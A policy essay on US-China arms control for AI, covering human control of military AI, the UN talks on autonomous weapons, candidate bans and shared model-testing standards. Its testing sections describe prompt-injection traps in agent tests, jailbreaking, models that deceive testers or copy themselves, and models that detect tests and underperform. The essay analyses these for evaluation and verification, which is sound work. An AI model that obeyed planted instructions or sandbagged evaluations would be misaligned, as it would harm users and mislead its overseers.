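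Trump and Xi extended the principle to conventional war in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Bessent. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that he told CNBC on 20 November this was among the major achievements of Trump's trip. He said both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI must not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second rule is narrower, so a ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second.

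Xinhua's account was vaguer. It quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi had said nearly the same thing at the White House in September, when he wanted AI development to be "always under human control", as quoted in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Neither remark mentions weapons. Since the governments released no written text, Bessent's statement is the main evidence for the military commitment. American diplomats gave his statement some support that week at UN talks in Geneva, where they said the two presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report cited in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* ("Killer robots are already here").

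TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough. A human might be "involved" by choosing a target, by approving a machine's choice or only by switching the machine on beforehand. The governments also have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

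Both militaries want the capability that this understanding might restrict. Liao said that the People's Liberation Army hopes to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Bessent sees no conflict, telling CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That holds only while keeping a human involved doesn't slow decisions down. If one side's commanders found that human involvement made them lose, they would want to know whether the other side was still complying. They would have no way to find out, because a missile launched by software does the same damage as one launched by an officer.

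### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have worked on these definitions since 2014, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons. The 1980 treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, which has let India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly block proposals to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

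China's stated position has been more favourable to a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists it among 40 countries that wanted new law, but with the qualification "on use only", which would let China go on developing the weapons. At that year's review conference, which the parties hold every five years, China's ambassador Li Song called on great powers to show restraint and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. The United States instead offered a non-binding code of conduct, which won little support.

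China has also proposed a very narrow definition of the weapons it would ban. In a 2022 working paper, its diplomats called an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it had a set of features, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could evolve beyond human expectations by learning. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A drone that hunts for tanks but can be recalled would be acceptable if it met the laws of war.

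Pressure for a treaty grew outside the CCW. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In a later resolution, the General Assembly asked the CCW's expert group to finish its draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from that text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

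The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and on the need for human judgement and control. A December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The chair explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the agreed definition also depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

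States reached consensus on the report only after changes that some delegates criticised. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil's delegate said that the report had lost its references to reliable and predictable weapons, and that its language on prohibitions was weaker. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already objected to earlier deletions. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to forbid autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such a weapon might not recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering.

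At the September meeting, the American delegate praised the new definition and asked for more time, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The Chinese delegate briefly welcomed the report and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for any new restriction and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

On 4 November the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, citing Newsweek, the Americans argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed, and would avoid separate legal regimes for states that ratified a treaty and states that did not. They also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. The argument about speed is fair, given how long the CCW takes, but the same flexibility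 would make it easy for governments to weaken the text.

The review conference opened on 16 November. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Negotiations ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations.

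Activists blamed both Russia and the United States for the weak result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). But diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said that Russia had obstructed in bad faith while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. This position was easy to take because Russia was certain to block a protocol and China's own definition would exempt most of its weapons. A Chinese offer to apply the September definition to a ban on use would be better evidence of what Beijing is willing to give up.

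### Drafting a ban on autonomous military action

Bessent's narrow rule could become a single sentence:

> No party shall allow an AI system to begin a major military action without a human decision.

Missile defence is the first difficulty. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so they set the defences to fire automatically. If switching on that mode counts as the human decision, an officer could also switch on an attack system and leave it unsupervised. If it doesn't count, and a large salvo of interceptors is a major action, the sentence would ban defences that both navies rely on. Turkey dealt with a similar problem in September by stating for the record that the experts' text allows autonomous self-protection within limits that a human has already authorised.

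An exception for shooting down missiles and drones would solve most of this. It should not cover crewed aircraft, because American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one in Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. It also needs a geographical limit, because the United States plans to put interceptors in orbit that would destroy missiles soon after launch, possibly above China. Chinese officials would probably not accept those as self-defence.

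Drone swarms expose a bigger gap. If an officer launches 500 drones with orders to destroy any tank in a valley, the sentence permits it because a human decided to begin the action, even though the officer doesn't know what the drones will hit, or when. A remotely controlled drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot chooses each target, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Under a useful distinction from the chair of the UN experts, attackers who have themselves picked out a particular formation have determined a "specific group of targets", but if they name only a category and the system finds the members, the system is choosing the targets.

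The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. These remain military, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

Decision-support software passes the first draft easily, because it only recommends and a person always approves. But approval can become a formality. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Antena 3. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. If a proper review takes $t$ minutes and there are $N$ targets a day, the number of reviewers on duty at any moment must be at least

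$$\frac{Nt}{1440}$$

If each target gets half an hour of review, checking 1,000 targets a day requires 21 reviewers on duty around the clock. The quality of human control therefore depends partly on staffing, and negotiators could at least discuss specific staffing levels.

A second draft takes account of all this:

> No party shall carry out an attack likely to kill more than 50 people, or any attack on another party's territory, unless a named commander with enough time and information to refuse has chosen the target or the specific group of targets. This does not apply to intercepting uncrewed weapons that have left the attacker's territory and are heading for the party's own territory or forces.

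The number 50 is arbitrary, and a commander could evade the limit by splitting one large attack into several small ones. The word "territory" is a bigger problem because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so in its view only the casualty threshold would apply there, where the two militaries are most likely to fight. The new wording does forbid the officer's order to destroy any tank in the valley, if the crews number more than 50. But the same drones could carry out a legal attack on a chosen column, and the only difference is a software setting that engineers could change overnight.

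### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Both countries have joined the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which already forbid them to make such weapons or help anyone else do so. A ban specific to AI would therefore mainly concern companies. It would require each government to stop its developers from releasing models that substantially help someone trying to make a pathogen or nerve agent.

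Neither Washington nor Beijing claims to want AI that can help make biological weapons, and both fear that terrorists will get it. China's 2025 safety framework lists the spread of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons among AI's risks. At the UN in September 2025, Trump promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. But the State Department has reported for years that it can't establish whether China eliminated its old biological weapons programme, which China denies ever having had.

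Outsiders could detect some breaches. An American institute could test what a Chinese open-weight model will explain about pathogens without Beijing's permission. A closed model is harder to examine, and outsiders could not test a secret model in a military laboratory. The ban would therefore hinder terrorists more than the two states. Chinese companies, which publish their weights more often, would bear more of the burden. The parties would also need to agree on a test of what counts as substantial help.

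### Attacks on critical infrastructure

A fourth ban would cover using AI to disable systems such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals in peacetime. Washington and Beijing have already accepted a similar limit that isn't specific to AI. In 2015, neither objected when the UN General Assembly endorsed voluntary norms under which states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure with cyber operations.

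The conduct of the United States and China since then suggests that both want to keep the option of cyberattacks on infrastructure. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers, whom they call Volt Typhoon, had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this and accuses American agencies of similar intrusions. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have written Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010.

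It is often hard to tell who caused a blackout, and AI makes this harder because criminals can now run attacks that once required a state. Preparation for an attack is even harder to identify because an intruder who is spying on a power company looks much like one who is getting ready to shut it down, and neither government would agree to stop spying.

A narrower ban might suit both China and the democracies better. They could agree never to release an AI agent that attacks and spreads by itself unless they have a reliable way to stop it. In 2017 Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it spread around the world, did about $10 billion of damage and hit Russian companies too. An AI agent that directs itself could do even more damage. Because it could also hit the country that released it, military planners would have a selfish reason to comply with this ban, which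 they don't have with a general promise to leave the other side's power grid alone.

### Repression

The last candidate ban would forbid governments from using AI for mass surveillance, for scoring citizens' behaviour or for tracking dissidents and minorities. In Xinjiang, Chinese police have used a system that combines checkpoint records, phone data and other personal information to pick out people for investigation, many of them Uyghurs. Chinese leaders regard such tools as part of keeping order and would see a ban as an attack on the Communist Party's rule.

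The American government does not fully support such bans either. Its immigration authorities use facial recognition and large databases to find people. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to drop its conditions against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. China was among them, but the recommendation has had little visible effect on its policing. The United States had already left UNESCO. Democracies have gone further among themselves. The European Union, for example, has banned social scoring by law.

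Breaches of a ban on using AI for repression would be easier to detect than breaches in a nuclear command centre, because journalists, researchers and refugees can often expose repression, as they did in Xinjiang. But detecting them would give Washington little leverage, because a government that broke the ban would be harming its own people, and the other government would lose nothing directly. If American negotiators insisted on this ban as part of a safety agreement, they would probably get no agreement. Democracies could instead restrict sales of surveillance technology without needing Beijing's consent.

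### Red lines from scientists and campaigners

Scientists from both countries agreed on a list of bans before their governments agreed on any. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have each won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, proposed five red lines. No AI system should

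- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about crossing the other lines.

Most of these red lines concern what an AI system does or can do, rather than what a government does with it. They therefore cover loss of control, which a ban on use mostly misses because a model could escape without anyone ordering it to. They are also harder to accept, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself crosses the fourth line even if its owner uses it only for defence, and both countries' leading laboratories now build models with strong hacking abilities. When the group met in Shanghai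 in July 2025, it proposed judging a system by both its ability to do something dangerous and its tendency to do it. That would allow a capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests, but someone would have to measure how reliably it refuses.

The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and staff of leading AI companies. It asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples included nuclear launch, mass surveillance and AI systems that nobody can shut down, but the call left governments to choose the red lines. This made it easier to collect signatures but postponed the hard part, which is agreeing on what to ban. The deadline is less than a month away, and the closest Washington and Beijing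 have come to such an agreement is the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen.

### Whether a norm can work without inspection

Defenders of such bans reply that some of the most successful limits on war have had no inspectors. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but not its possession, and had no verification system. Germany and Britain both held large stocks in the Second World War, yet neither used gas against the other on the battlefield. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons, again without inspectors. A Chinese company had been offering one for sale and the United States had been developing several, but no army has used them widely.

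The norm against using poison gas has also failed at times. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Neither victim could reply in kind, as Britain and Germany could. The norm held best where an attack was easy to recognise and the victim could retaliate. Blinding lasers were easier to give up because they added little to what armies could do with ordinary weapons.

A pledge on cyber theft had a more mixed result. In 2015 Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies. The security firm FireEye then saw far fewer Chinese intrusions, although the decline had started about a year before the pledge. Before the pledge, American officials had also indicted five Chinese officers and threatened sanctions. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The pledge needed no inspectors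 because victims could detect many of the thefts, but China seems to have kept it only as long as it expected to be punished for breaking it.

Retaliation could support a ban on infrastructure attacks in the same way, when the victim can identify the attacker. It would do little to enforce a ban on autonomous military action, because the victim of a strike wouldn't know whether a human had chosen the target. Each military would have to enforce that ban itself, through rules of engagement, training and officers who refuse to let a machine decide. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement in American military decisions, but Congress has not passed them. If it did, Chinese officials could at least read the rule that American commanders had to follow, and American officials could ask Beijing to publish its own.

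## Shared testing standards

A ban on AI that helps terrorists make a pathogen requires a way to decide how much help is too much. Developers and government institutes try to answer such questions with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An American institute can report that a Chinese model is dangerous while a Chinese laboratory reports that it is safe, and neither government has much reason to believe the other country's report. If both countries tested in the same way, they could at least compare their results.

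### The steps of a shared test

The two sides would start by choosing risk areas. Biological weapons, hacking and loss of control are the most likely choices, because developers in both countries already test for them. "Hacking" is too broad to test, so negotiators would have to specify a threat, such as a criminal with little training who uses a model to break into a hospital's network. Testers would then need tasks that stand in for that threat. For hacking, they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

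A common protocol fixes how testers set those tasks: which tools the model gets, how much text it may produce before they stop it, how many attempts it has and who scores the result. Such details can change the answer completely. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

which is 40% for ten attempts. An American laboratory that allowed one attempt and a Chinese one that allowed ten would report 5% and 40% for the same model. The higher figure is usually more relevant, since a criminal can keep trying. Testers also have to work hard to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A government that wanted its models to pass could follow the protocol to the letter and tell its testers not to try very hard.

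It therefore matters who runs the test. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a good result. A national institute is more independent of the company, though not of its own government. A rival country's institute would be the most convincing tester, but it would also learn the most from the test.

The parties must then say which version of the model they mean. A chatbot that refuses to discuss anthrax may still know a lot about it, so measuring its knowledge requires a version without the refusals, while measuring its safeguards requires the version that the public will use. With open-weight models, users can remove the safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore recommend testing what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after training it further. They cite research in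 which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. An agreement would also have to say whether it covers models that a company uses internally and hasn't released. (Proving that the tested model is the one in use is a separate problem of verification.)

Test results need error margins. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87% may be no better.

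Error margins matter most when a result is supposed to trigger action. Suppose the parties agree that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve half of a certain class of hacking tasks, and a new model solves 45 out of 100. The approximate 95% interval is

$$0.45 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.45 \pm 0.10$$

or 35% to 55%. A cautious rule would apply once the top of that range passed 50%, and a permissive one only when the bottom did. Negotiators who had shaken hands on "50%" could still disagree about this model. With 1,000 tasks the margin would shrink to about three points, but good tasks are expensive to write.

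The action could be a delay in release, tighter security or a call to the other government. Even developers in the same country don't agree on which action to take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that their safety frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require testing and how drastic their planned responses are. Some include deleting a model's weights, while others go no further than pausing development.

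### How much each side would show

Governments could share testing to very different degrees.

| Arrangement | What happens | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Each country tests its own models in the same way | The protocol |
| Mutual recognition | Each accepts the other's results | Results, with enough records to make them credible |
| Joint tests | Teams from both test the same model together | The testers' tools and skills |
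| Access to each other's models | Each tests the other's models before release | The models' abilities and weaknesses |

Mutual recognition is common in trade. American and European regulators, for example, accept each other's inspections of medicine factories after spending years checking each other's methods. With AI, each government would have to trust tests run by the other, which may want its own companies to pass.

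Close allies have already tested models together before release, as the American and British institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The United States and China have unequal access to each other's models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of DeepSeek's open-weight models in 2025 without the company's help, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the strongest American models. Exchanging access would therefore give China something new, while the United States would gain much less, mainly the chance to test Chinese models before release.

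### The institute network and its joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the main body for shared testing, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists the first members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Commission. China has not joined.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. Rivals may find measurement easier to discuss than safety, which soon raises the question of whose models are unsafe.

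In its second exercise, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore's institute ran the tests, and speakers of each language judged the answers. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, by up to 10 or 15 percentage points, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Mandarin and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

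The third exercise covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked the agent to commit fraud or steal private information. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger of the two models behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller in 14% to 35%. In the earlier exercise, some categories had reached about 99%.

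Those figures are less alarming than they look, because the testers also counted it as a failure when an agent refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. The comparison with the earlier exercise is also rough, because the models and tasks were different.

The findings about the testing itself are more useful for a US-China protocol. Two other AI models also graded the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. If China and the US relied on such graders, the same behaviour could look worse in Chinese than in English, and Chinese officials would reasonably suspect bias. Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. One of them invented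 a false identity as asked, but warned that such simulations should be used responsibly.

In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office tested models' hacking ability. On the easier of two sets of tasks, each model solved about half the tasks only some of the time, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its ability. Allowing more than a million tokens of text made little difference. That probably won't last, because a stronger model may make better use of a larger budget, and testers bound by a treaty that fixed the limit at today's level would then underestimate that model.

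The United States belongs to the network but took part in neither of these exercises, although the hacking tests used American software. So the most developed form of joint testing has involved neither of the two leading AI powers, and most of the models tested were open-weight, which anyone can examine. The exercises have shown that institutes can agree on translations, scoring and settings.

In 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside testers. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Chinese testers could adopt the guidance without joining the network.

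### How China tests its models

China's nearest equivalent to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research bodies launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. The association seems to exist mainly to represent China abroad and has no large testing staff. An American institute that wanted to compare results would therefore probably work with one of the members.

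Chinese regulators already require developers to test public chatbots before launch. Their technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens the state, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Chinese officials therefore have experience with compulsory testing that US officials lack, but mostly for risks unrelated to weapons. The government's 2025 safety framework advises developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework doesn't set a test score at which a developer has to act.

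The most detailed Chinese thresholds come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 sets red lines for outcomes that are never acceptable and yellow lines for early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only ordinary precautions. The yellow line is based partly on American practice. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents it as an addition to policies like Anthropic's, under which a company tightens its safeguards as its models become more capable.

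The Shanghai researchers then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven risk areas. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people. In February 2026 the laboratory published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), with 17 harder hacking scenarios. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own tests, presented in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). China therefore has people who can do this work. But the 2025 results are old by the standards of AI, and a laboratory that also builds models is not a fully independent tester.

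A few Chinese developers now test their models before publishing the weights. Z.AI first let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3, then gave other users access through its servers, and published the weights once the safety tests were complete. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, propose this procedure for releases in the yellow zone and would suspend releases in the red zone. The procedure is voluntary, so a competitor that wants to release sooner could skip it.

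### Where the thresholds differ

American thresholds also come mostly from companies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers, including Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), promised to publish safety frameworks. Many of the resulting frameworks name capabilities that would lead the developer to pause deployment or strengthen security, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

Testers in the two countries have reached similar positions on biological risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model's capability as "high" if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model gave dangerous help with such weapons. Two months later, the Shanghai researchers said they could not rule out that most of the models they had tested were in the yellow zone for biological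 and chemical risk. Both groups no longer had tests that could show the models were safe, though neither had proved that they were dangerous.

OpenAI's "high" level for hacking covered models that could, without human help, attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish or find and exploit serious flaws. In 2025 the Shanghai researchers found no model above even their warning level for hacking, but models have since improved so much that this result is weak evidence of how a Chinese tester would rate them today.

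Results on loss of control are harder to compare because the testers measure different things. OpenAI's framework tracked how much a model speeds up AI research. A model at the "high" level would help as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Shanghai researchers also tested whether models could copy themselves and whether they deceived people, and some reasoning models reached the yellow zone on those tests. A model could therefore pass in one country and fail in the other even if the testers in both were careful.

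OpenAI and Chinese testers differ in the priority they give to persuasion as a risk. In 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked in its framework, although other developers added sections on manipulation that year. Chinese testers kept it among the risks they assess, which fits the Chinese security minister's emphasis on deepfakes and influence operations.

Tse and colleagues would set the threshold lower for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor or recall them, and would also adjust it for a society's ability to withstand the harm. That is sensible for one country, but anyone can download an open model. A release that Chinese testers judged tolerable for a well-defended China could still do serious damage in a country with weaker hospitals or computer security. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones,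 which would include many Chinese releases. American officials who worry about those models would probably object.

### What rivals can safely work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for research on which rivals could cooperate without either side regretting it. It assesses four areas by whether joint research might advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage.

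| Area | Chance of leaking capability | Other main danger | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written protocols and definitions | Minimal, if they record what everyone knows | One country bends the standards to favour its firms | Easier |
| Research on verification | Low for most methods | A hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Easier |
| Shared infrastructure, such as software and computers | Some, since it can serve many purposes, though both sides gain | Sabotage or misuse of shared computers | Harder |
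| Evaluations | Significant if testers share elicitation techniques | Exposure of weapons or hacking expertise | Harder |

Sharing elicitation methods is a problem because the techniques that reveal a model's abilities can also improve its performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built step-by-step reasoning into their products. An American tester who taught Chinese colleagues such techniques might also be helping them improve their own models.

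These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of each area. Protocols are safe largely because they contain little that is new, but they can still be worth having. For example, Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident, which the channel between Washington and Beijing lacks. The good score for verification applies only to designing the instruments. Letting a rival use them in a data centre is much riskier, and many inspections in the history of arms control have failed.

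Some evaluations are less sensitive than others. Work on whether a test is reliable, or whether a model makes false or biased statements, reveals little about weapons. The network's exercises on fraud and languages were of this kind, so China could have taken part with little risk.

### Tests that are dangerous to share

A good biological test may contain detailed questions about making a weapon and the correct answers, which together amount to a manual. A record of successful jailbreaks likewise shows how to misuse the model, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. The Canadian guidance therefore advises testers to describe how they built and checked such a dataset, perhaps with some invented examples, and to share the real contents only with vetted recipients.

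Sharing a test can also ruin it. Once questions become public, they tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. A rival developer who knew the questions could instead train a model to fail them and so look harmless. A weapons programme could also use the questions to measure its own progress.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts information from biological tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public can see the research question, general methods and main findings. Trusted networks also see detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat. Specific weaknesses and private datasets go only to those who need them, such as the developer or a national security agency. American officials would be very unlikely to admit a Chinese state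 laboratory to a trusted network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some categories of information even from allies in the rest of their network.

The two countries could still compare secret tests without exchanging them. Each would run its own biological test on the same open-weight models and announce only a risk level for each model. If their risk levels matched for a dozen models of varying ability, each country would have some evidence that the other's test was about as strict as its own. Keeping the tests secret would make it harder to find out why any results differed.

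Closed models need more elaborate testing arrangements, because the owner wants to hide the model and the tester wants to hide the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that existing arrangements protect testers especially poorly. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can usually read every question. Researchers have built early versions of sealed computing environments that keep test data private, but two hostile governments would also have to trust the chips and software that these environments run on.

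### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester with roughly the access of an employee, including a building pass, an account on internal systems, unreleased models to test and permission to question staff. They can see whether the company made a serious effort in its own tests and how its models behave in everyday work. Seeing everyday behaviour is particularly useful for assessing the risk of loss of control, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

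Evaluators who spend months beside a company's engineers may start to see things as the engineers do, and the company can threaten to end their access. To reduce the first risk, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one nuclear power plant. Evaluators would also need the right to report a serious danger without the company's consent.

OpenAI is unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator the access its staff have, and Moonshot is unlikely to give it to an American. The evaluator would see training methods, security arrangements and unreleased products, all of which a spy would look for. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can also count as exporting it to that person's country.

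The INF Treaty offers a more limited precedent. From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what left the plants but did not work on the factory floor. The AI equivalent would be a foreign team that tests a finished model through a controlled connection shortly before its release. The team would learn a good deal about the model but almost nothing about how the company made it. This arrangement would lack most of the benefits of embedding, including the chance to find dangers in models that the company never releases.

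Each country could instead embed its own evaluators and exchange their conclusions, but then each government would have to believe its rival's employees. Evaluators from a third country might be easier to accept. Singapore is an obvious candidate because its institute ran the network's language tests and has good contacts in China. The steering committee of Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), on priorities for safety research, includes Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. However, helping to set research priorities is a much smaller step than letting foreign evaluators into a laboratory.

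### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists compared two ways of measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, going further than AI testers have yet gone. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments couldn't agree on how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred to measure earth tremors from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Both methods were used at both sites.

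Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. The dispute was partly about geology, because hard rock at the Soviet site carried shock waves well and could make explosions there look larger from abroad than they were. Direct measurements helped calibrate the instruments. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed.

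An open-weight model could serve the same purpose as those two explosions. Both countries would know exactly what they were testing, so any difference in the results would have to come from their methods. The comparison fails for a closed model whose owner wants it to look weak, because a model, unlike a bomb, can detect that it is being tested and underperform.

In the early 1960s, the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. When China asked for help with such locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared the information would reveal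 too much about American warheads.

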